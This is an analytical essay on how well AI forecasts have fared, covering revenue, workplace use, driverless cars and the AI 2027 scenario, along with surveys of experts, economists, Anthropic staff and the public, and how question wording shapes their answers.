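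| Starting revenue | Growth over the year | Result for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion (shown to respondents) | doubles | $9.4 billion |
| $4.7 billion | triples | $14.1 billion |
| $6.4 billion (true level) | doubles | $12.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion | triples | $19.2 billion |
| $4.7 billion | grows 4.75-fold, as it did | $22.3 billion |
| *$6.4 billion* | *grows 4.75-fold* | *$30.4 billion* |

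The median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. If the typical respondent started from $4.7 billion, a forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth, and the error splits into a part for the starting figure and a part for the growth:

30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4)

1.9 ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

On this reading, the old starting figure and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error. With the right starting figure and the same assumed growth, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, still more than $8 billion too low.

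The old figure may explain less of the miss than this suggests. Growth from that figure to $16 billion would be 3.4 times, faster than the doubling or tripling that many respondents described. But $16 billion is 2.5 times the true starting level, which fits their descriptions, so many of them may have known or guessed that revenue had risen since August. If they did, their whole error was in the growth rate. The old figure therefore explains at most about half of the miss and possibly none of it.

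An outdated figure distorts a forecast less if the forecaster notices its date. A respondent who treated the $4.7 billion as an August figure, and expected revenue to triple every 12 months, would have allowed for 16 months of growth and forecast about $20 billion.

Some people may have misread the question and forecast the total earned during 2025, which would be lower than the annualized figure for December. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. Epoch AI doubts that confusion explains much, since anyone who multiplied the figure on the page would have reached an annualized number anyway. Nine forecasters on Metaculus answered the same question in February 2025, when they could have known the December 2024 figures. Their median was $18.2 billion, and they gave less than a 5% chance to anything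 above $40 billion. The sample is very small, but it suggests that newer information alone would not have fixed the forecast.

Revenue continued to beat forecasts in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of December, which he thinks may be too high. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that one company would be earning $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest-earning company had reached only $60 billion by the spring. *How Did Leopold Do?*, a review of his predictions, calls this his clearest miss.

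The companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that when a customer buys access through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the full price. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI. The accounting difference can't explain why the total at the end of 2025 was nearly double the forecast, since OpenAI was the bigger of the two then.

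### Hours of work done with AI

The LEAP panel also underestimated AI use at work. In 2025 the organisers asked what share of all American working hours people would spend with help from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The median expert forecast 4% for the end of 2025, and Todd gives the outcome as 5.7%.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they showed the panel a figure of 2% for September 2024, from an early version of a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The study's economists later revised it, and the new midpoint for November 2024 was 4.1%. So the median expert's forecast for the end of 2025 was slightly below the revised estimate of AI use a year earlier.

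The experts expected use to double from the 2% they were shown to 4%. That starting figure was later revised to 4.1%, and use grew by only about 40% from there, to 5.7%. The experts' forecast was too low because their starting figure was too low, even though they overestimated growth. Had they applied the same doubling to the revised figure, they would have forecast 8.2%, well above the outcome. Comparing only the 4% forecast with the 5.7% outcome would wrongly suggest that experts underestimate how fast AI spreads. These calculations are rough, since the revised estimate for 2024 ranges from 1.6% to 6.6%.

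*Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, gives more recent figures. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of work hours spent using it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Workers' estimates of the time AI saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all working hours.

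The panel's experts forecast 8% of hours for 2027 and 18% for 2030, while the median member of the public said 10% for 2030. If the rise from 4.1% to 6.3% took seven quarters, linear growth at that rate would bring the share to about 12% at the end of 2030, and exponential growth would bring it to about 19%. The experts' forecast is close to the exponential projection, and the public's is slightly below the linear one. Two years of survey data isn't enough to tell which forecast is better. Todd's forecast of 12% by 2027 would require use to nearly double in 18 months.

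Some of the panelists saw a problem with the measure. One asked how to count a legal brief that used to take five hours and now takes 30 minutes with AI. The worker spends only half an hour with AI's help, although AI has changed five hours of work. If AI replaces an accountant, the accountant's hours drop out of the count. The share of hours could therefore level off or fall while AI's effect on work keeps growing.

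Estimates of how widely people use AI depend heavily on whom the surveys ask. A Federal Reserve staff note, summarised by TechInformed, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted it. A 2022 forecast of "40% adoption" by 2025 could have been much too high, almost exact or much too low, depending on which survey was used to check it.

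AI also assists only a small share of working time, even though workers use it in nearly every occupation. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. AI assists about one working hour in 16. People who see it in every office they visit can easily overestimate how much working time it assists.

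### Public concern, output and jobs

The AI Digest respondents' clearest overestimate was about public opinion. They forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, but the actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% in 2024. A few respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to seize public attention.

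Epoch AI cautions against reading much into this, since many forecasters probably picked a small round number without much thought. The poll also counts only each person's top worry, so someone who fears AI but fears rising prices more counts as unconcerned about AI. Still, the forecasters expected the share to grow more than fourfold, and it rose by roughly half. They thought about AI most days, which may have made it easy to imagine that everyone else did too.

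Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by 2026, and Todd, who agreed with them, writes that none has appeared. This is weak evidence of their skill, because a forecast of no change would also have been right. Murphy and colleagues cite several studies that found small effects on overall employment, but an average can hide a change concentrated in a few groups. Another study they cite, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, points to a significant fall in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI.

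AI did affect output through investment, separately from any effect on workers' productivity. The economist Jason Furman estimated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, which includes AI investment, accounted for 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. After allowing for what people would otherwise have done with the money, he put AI's contribution at about half of economic growth. A 2023 forecast that AI would barely affect GDP by 2025 may therefore have been wrong, even if the forecaster was right to expect little gain in productivity.

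Forecasts of private investment in AI were sometimes very good. One LEAP panelist pointed out that Goldman Sachs had predicted in 2023 that this investment would reach $132 billion in 2024, and the actual figure was about $130 billion. The bank's estimate for 2023 was less accurate, at $110 billion when the actual figure was $93 billion.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

The best-known overestimates concern particular jobs. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists, and many have trouble hiring enough of them.

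In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His original remark combined a forecast about capability with one about jobs. The forecast about capability was partly right, because AI systems have matched specialists on many narrow image-reading tasks, and American regulators have approved hundreds of AI tools for radiology. The forecast about jobs also required hospitals to trust the tools enough to let them work alone, insurers and courts to accept that, and the number of scans to stay about the same. Radiologists also do much besides reading images, such as advising other doctors and carrying out procedures.

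Forecasters of self-driving cars were wrong by very different amounts, depending on what they promised. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to experience such cars within five years. He was about three years too early, as Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none carrying passengers without a driver. Ford promised in 2016 to put cars without steering wheels into commercial service by 2021, but closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Brin had forecast that the technology would exist somewhere, while Musk and Ford had forecast large-scale production and use.

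Driverless taxis now run in several American cities, but they accounted for only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. LEAP's median expert expects 20% by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expects 8%. To reach 20%, the share would have to double about once a year for six years. The missed dates of the 2010s show that driverless taxis started late, but not how fast their use will grow now that they have started, so those dates alone don't make the experts' figure naive.

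Famous failures can't show how often such forecasts fail, but these suggest what goes wrong. Hinton, Musk and Ford all inferred how millions of people would respond to a machine from what it could do, or would soon do. A LEAP panelist made a similar complaint about a newer forecast from Dario Amodei, that AI would be doing 90% of coding within six months. The panelist called it a "fantastic dud" if taken as a claim about the whole United States.

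A forecast can also change society before the technology does, because people act on it. An 18-year-old choosing a degree in 2026 is guessing at the job market of 2030, and may decide against programming because of what AI might do by then. This can happen without AI first spreading slowly through firms, and even if the students are as wrong about programmers as Hinton was about radiologists.

### Writing the future as a story

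Survey respondents forecast a few quantities chosen in advance. Another method is to write a dated, step-by-step account of the future and work out what would have to be true for each step to follow from the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on governance at OpenAI, did this in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The unsigned review *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits the essay with predicting the boom in chatbots and the rise of models that reason in written steps.

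In the essay, Kokotajlo also imagined AI making propaganda and censorship far more powerful, and the internet splitting into hostile zones. Effects of that size have not appeared. Second Thoughts quotes one of the people behind a later scenario, *AI 2027*, as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared." Kokotajlo's essay was more accurate about AI's capabilities than about its political effects.

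Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025 through his research group, the AI Futures Project. The scenario begins with unreliable AI agents in 2025, has AI take over more and more of AI research, and reaches superintelligence by December 2027. In February 2026 the project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, ten months of progress in the scenario would take a little over 15 months.

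The scores behind the average varied widely. Company revenue and market value together scored 80%, but one of the graders later commented at Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than at the time of the grading, and that market value was by then about on track. Todd adds that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research.

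Most of that low score came from a wrong starting point. The forecasters later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the scenario. By late 2025, the speed-up was about what they had believed it to be in early 2025, so comparing the two estimates shows hardly any progress, although they think there was a good deal. LEAP's experts made the opposite mistake, starting from a figure for AI use that was too low.

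By the middle of 2026 the gap had narrowed. Todd reports an updated estimate that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Stretching the whole timeline to match would move superintelligence from December 2027 to between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. This is only arithmetic, though, and neither grading could test the part of the scenario in which AI research feeds on itself and speeds up sharply in 2027. Todd also notes that the scenario described the path its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

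A story can also change what readers believe without giving them any evidence. In 1978 the psychologist John Carroll published two experiments on this. On the day before the 1976 American presidential election, he had people imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though both groups had the same information about the election. He found the same kind of effect when people imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team.

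People also tend to judge an event more likely when it is easy to imagine. In a 1985 study by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, students read about an invented disease and imagined having it. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, imagining them made students think they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining them made students think it less likely. Quoidbach and colleagues suspected that the end-of-history illusion comes from the same mistake of treating what is hard to imagine as unlikely. A vivid scenario of life in 2029 would push people the other way, but how easily they can imagine it isn't evidence of whether it will happen.

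The more serious objection to scenarios is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together as more likely than one of them alone. The rule it breaks is simple:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though the first group's question also covered any suspension that followed an invasion. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

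Every detail in *AI 2027* gives the next event a cause, which makes the story more convincing, but it also adds one more thing that could turn out differently. Suppose a scenario makes 20 predictions, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. The chance that all of them come true is about 1%, but on average 16 will. A reader who believes the whole story has therefore made the conjunction error, while rejecting it because one detail failed ignores the 16 that were probably right.

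Lists of separate predictions avoid the problem, since each prediction can be right on its own. The State of AI Report, a yearly review run by investors, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. By its own grading, 33 of its 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. But a list doesn't show how one change might lead to another, as a scenario can. For example, a list of predicted benchmarks and revenues would not have prompted anyone to ask what 18-year-olds would do when they heard about them.

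The conjunction rule also applies to the future that most people assume without writing it down. For offices, schools, courts and elections all to work in 2029 much as they do now, many separate claims must be true together. This feels like a single safe assumption because nobody has to imagine the parts. Writing it out as a dated story, as detailed as *AI 2027*, would make it easier to see that its probability also falls as claims are added. Someone who read both stories would be better placed to judge them than the people in Carroll's experiment, who had each imagined only one winner.

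## What people now expect, and how the question shapes the answer

Most of the AI forecasts scored so far concern 2025 and 2026. Pollsters and research groups also collect expectations for 2030 and beyond, which nobody can score yet. Comparing these expectations is still useful because it shows that some groups agree about today's AI but disagree about 2030, and that small changes in a question can move the answer by decades.

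### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

In August 2026 Anthropic compared the American public's expectations with those of its own staff. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll between 9 and 12 August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The last two rows of the table come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Anthropic's researchers calculated the growth figures from respondents' other answers.

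| Expectation for 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own present work that AI will be able to do | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work | 5% | over half |
| Median economic growth implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |
| US unemployment, now 4.2% | most say about 8% or less | most say above 12% |

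The rows on work and unemployment cover only employed Americans. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults about the Nobel-level discovery again in September, the public's figure had risen to 44%.

Anthropic staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current systems could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. For each task in the poll, between 19% and 40% of Americans said AI would never be able to do it, while at most 2% of staff said so.

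The public and the staff rated today's systems similarly on one difficult task, which suggests that they start from a similar picture of AI and expect different speeds of progress. If the public's picture were simply out of date, its ratings should have been lower. But this evidence is weak, because some of the public may have guessed, and staff who know the newest models may also have a stricter idea of what a publishable study requires. The groups' experience certainly differs. On tasks that suit AI, 59% of staff said they needed a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work.

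Experience with AI may account for part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to be able to do at least seven of the poll's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic staff. Cause and effect could run either way, since people who expect a lot from AI have more reason to use it. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. That lead could explain why staff expect the same changes sooner, but not why so many Americans expect some of them never to happen.

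The expectations of Claude's customers are closer to those of the staff. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 customers, more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*. Those who already delegated more of their work to Claude expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks.

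### Surprise, worry and revised forecasts

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of 1,397 American adults surveyed in March 2026 said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. These answers rest on memory, and hindsight bias should make people forget how surprised they were, so it is notable that half still reported surprise. But some may have said "faster" to express worry, since 80% of the same people were concerned about AI.

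People's surprise at AI's pace probably did not come from their own daily lives. In the same poll, 21% said AI affected their day-to-day life a lot and 17% said not at all. Those answers had hardly changed since April 2025, even though the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over that time. People also expect the effects to fall on others. Seventy percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those employed worried that it would make their own job obsolete.

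Most polls ask whether AI is moving too fast, which is a question about what people want. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October, 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes one respondent, Kelly Opp of Albuquerque, who expects AI to keep progressing fast and isn't bothered by the speed. What people expect can differ from what they want, so the 64% doesn't measure how many are surprised by AI's speed.

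Even on this simpler question, the answer options affect the results. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The other 16% chose "not sure". Excluding them, 75% said "too quickly", so opinions in February and October may have differed quite a lot even though the headline figures are nearly identical. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast".

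Asking the same people the same question twice is a better way to see whether their expectations have changed. The eighth wave of the LEAP expert panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question the panel had answered nine months earlier. Panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers.

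| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All the groups' answers rose slightly. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The superforecasters' answers rose most and ended near the experts', while the public's barely changed.

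Another pair of answers from the same wave is hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate, by METR's method, took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The median expert also gave an even chance that it would reach eight hours in 2030 or earlier. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so getting there during 2030 would imply a doubling every 29 to 39 months.

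| Group | Expected by end of 2026 | Even chance of eight hours by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The panelists may have expected a sharp slowdown, and the group's medians may come from different people. But one question gave a date and asked for a length, while the other gave a length and asked for a date. People often answer these two kinds of question as if they were about different things. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

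### Why economists expect fast AI and ordinary growth

Economists expect large advances in AI's capabilities but only a small change in economic growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. It described three states that AI might reach by the end of 2030, and a capability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability.

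In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

| Scenario for 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of yearly US growth, 2025–2029 |
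|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| *All things considered* | | *2.5%* |

The economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress and forecast growth barely above the recent 2.4%. Their answers are consistent, since weighting the three growth figures by their probabilities gives almost exactly 2.5%. The puzzle is why they think even rapid progress would add so little to growth.

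The forecasts for the years up to 2030 are easy to explain. The scenarios only have to come true by the end of 2030, so AI as capable as the rapid scenario describes might arrive after the period those forecasts cover. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are more revealing. The economists expected growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, both less than the 4.06% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The extra percentage point would still make the economy about a quarter larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

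One explanation is that the economists anchored on past growth. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility because the survey's website prominently displayed historical data next to each question. Members of the public in Karger's survey forecast growth of 2.4%, or 3.5% if they assumed the rapid scenario, while US adults' answers to Anthropic's poll implied 5.4%. People who had seen a graph of past growth may have stayed close to it, but the comparison is loose, because Karger's figures are five-year averages that people stated and Anthropic's is a rate for 2030 that researchers inferred.

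The other explanation is that diffusion really is slow. Economists gave this reason most often in their written comments, according to the summary in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. They also mentioned the time it takes to build power plants and data centers, and an aging population. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people and organizations can change their habits, rules and ways of working, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They think AI may transform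 the economy as electricity did, but over decades.

Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation for the 2040s. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, by which time most of the adoption would have happened. They also expected output per hour to grow by 4% a year, but the share of adults in the labor force to fall to 55%, which would hold down total output. Anyone who thinks 3.5% is too low has to argue that AI will add more to an hour of work than the economists assume, or that organizations will reorganize around it faster.

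Karger and colleagues tried to find out what the economists disagree about. They asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each outcome, fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves. For the analysis they merged the slow and moderate scenarios. Then they split the total spread of the pooled forecasts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

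Each part divides again into individual economists' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. The table gives the shares for economic growth.

| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about growth, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will come true | 4.9% | 5.0% |
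| Disagreement about which scenario will come true | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The economists disagree far more about how a given level of AI would affect the economy than about whether AI will reach that level. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham (2025), who argued that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ about the pace of AI progress.

The 0.3% is small partly because the economists think AI progress matters little for growth. Those at the lower and upper quartiles gave the rapid scenario chances of 6.7% and 20%. Since the typical economist thinks rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that difference in belief should move a forecast by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 17%, the figure implied by the answers of Anthropic's staff, the same difference would move it by about two points. Karger and colleagues add that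 two people could picture different capabilities under the same label, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics.

The analysis also can't distinguish anchoring from an expectation of slow diffusion. If all the economists had stayed too close to the same graph, the variance would not reveal their shared error, because it measures how far their answers are from one another, not from the truth. LEAP's February 2026 survey can't distinguish them either. Its panelists gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than those in Karger's study did, but forecast nearly the same economic outcomes. Both anchoring and confidence that institutions change slowly would produce that result.

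An experiment could quickly test the anchoring explanation. Researchers could show a random third of economists the usual graph of American growth since 1980, another third a graph that begins in 1950, and the rest no graph. If forecasts for the rapid scenario differed between the groups, the graph would be influencing them. Researchers could also ask for growth forecasts assuming that AI already assists with half of all working hours. That assumption would remove most of the delay in adoption, so economists who expect slow diffusion should raise their forecasts substantially.

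Data on use and productivity will be more decisive but take longer to arrive. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI for work every day rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% that November, while the share who never did fell from 58% to 45%. Economists forecast overall that AI would assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030. The straight-line projection from the St. Louis Fed's figures already reaches about 11% at the start of that year, so the economists may have been slightly low even on use. If use far exceeds their forecast and productivity rises with it, they anchored on the recent past. If use exceeds the forecast but productivity stays flat for years, Narayanan and Kapoor's account looks better.

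### Every task or every occupation

The surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace began in 2016 provide the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. The surveys include two questions about the same future: when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The dates are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening.

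| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2047 | 2110 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures come from Adamczewski's reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The later figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey published in September 2026.

Taken literally, the answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task they can do every occupation, and the occupation date can't be later than the task date. Yet the surveyed researchers put it 63 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. The report on the latest survey does not fully explain the gap, but suggests that the definitions and the way of asking contribute.

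Half of the researchers were given fixed probabilities and estimated, for instance, how many years it would take for an event to have a 50% chance of happening. The other half were given fixed years and estimated, for instance, the chance of the event happening within 20 years. Adamczewski reports the median answers from 2023.

| Milestone | Asked for the time until a 50% chance | Asked for the chance within a set time |
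|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

For the same milestone, the typical researcher gave a 50% chance by 2043 or by 2063, depending on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging curves fitted to both kinds of answer. Adamczewski prefers to combine the task and occupation questions as well and to take the median curve, which moves the date to 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He calls his confidence in the median "very low", but he is much more confident that reports should show the range of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of researchers gave chances from 1% to 60%.

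This problem affects forecasts for the next few years as much as forecasts for the 2040s, because Adamczewski finds that the press reports the "every task" date far more often, and readers who see only that date will anchor on the earlier one. Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, since the wording stays the same between surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the "every task" date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then 13 years earlier in the following year, when ChatGPT came out. The "every occupation" date moved 48 years earlier in that same year. Researchers whose dates moved so far in a year probably did not base them on a stable estimate of the pace of progress.

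LEAP's wording caused a different problem, because it asked panelists to estimate what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first presented the experts' average of 23% as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after a reader's critique, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. Karger and colleagues also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so their 61% is partly a forecast of other people's judgement.

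### Who answers, and what they have at stake

Who is asked can matter as much as how the question is worded. In December 2024, the survey team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The combined forecast for "every task" was 2042. AI Digest's survey, run at nearly the same time, had a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That milestone is somewhat easier to reach, but those respondents also followed AI unusually closely.

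A looser definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can lead some experts to say that it already exists. In October 2026, 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews said so, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, provided it comes this century, but LEAP's definition is stricter. AI must beat professionals who are better than 90% of their peers in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel must agree that this has happened.

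The public's views differ between samples too. In LEAP's eighth wave, 42% of the public and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that asked 5,410 adults nearly the same question in August 2024. Pew found that 17% of the public and 56% of experts expected a positive effect, according to WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*. The expert figures are nearly the same, but the public figure is more than twice as high in LEAP's sample. Public opinion could have changed between the surveys, but the Quinnipiac polls suggest it was becoming more pessimistic, so the difference more likely comes from who agrees to forecast AI for a research institute.

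Forecasts by employees of AI companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic sells AI, and TecnoAndroid points out that the value of such companies depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. People who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to take a job there. Yet the staff work with models that the public has not seen, and most of them also predicted unemployment above 12%, which is unlikely to help promote the company. A survey can't show how much of their forecasts comes from knowledge, and how much from hope or the beliefs of the people around them.

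It also cannot measure accuracy. Company leaders did fairly well in Todd's review, but he was mostly scoring forecasts of capability. Anthropic's staff were also asked about growth and unemployment, on which they have no comparable record. Their prediction about a Nobel-level discovery will be hard to score even in 2030, because someone would have to judge which discoveries deserve the prize. The question about a complete scientific study is clearer, and by the end of 2027 it should be possible to check whether the nine in ten staff or the doubtful majority of the public were right.
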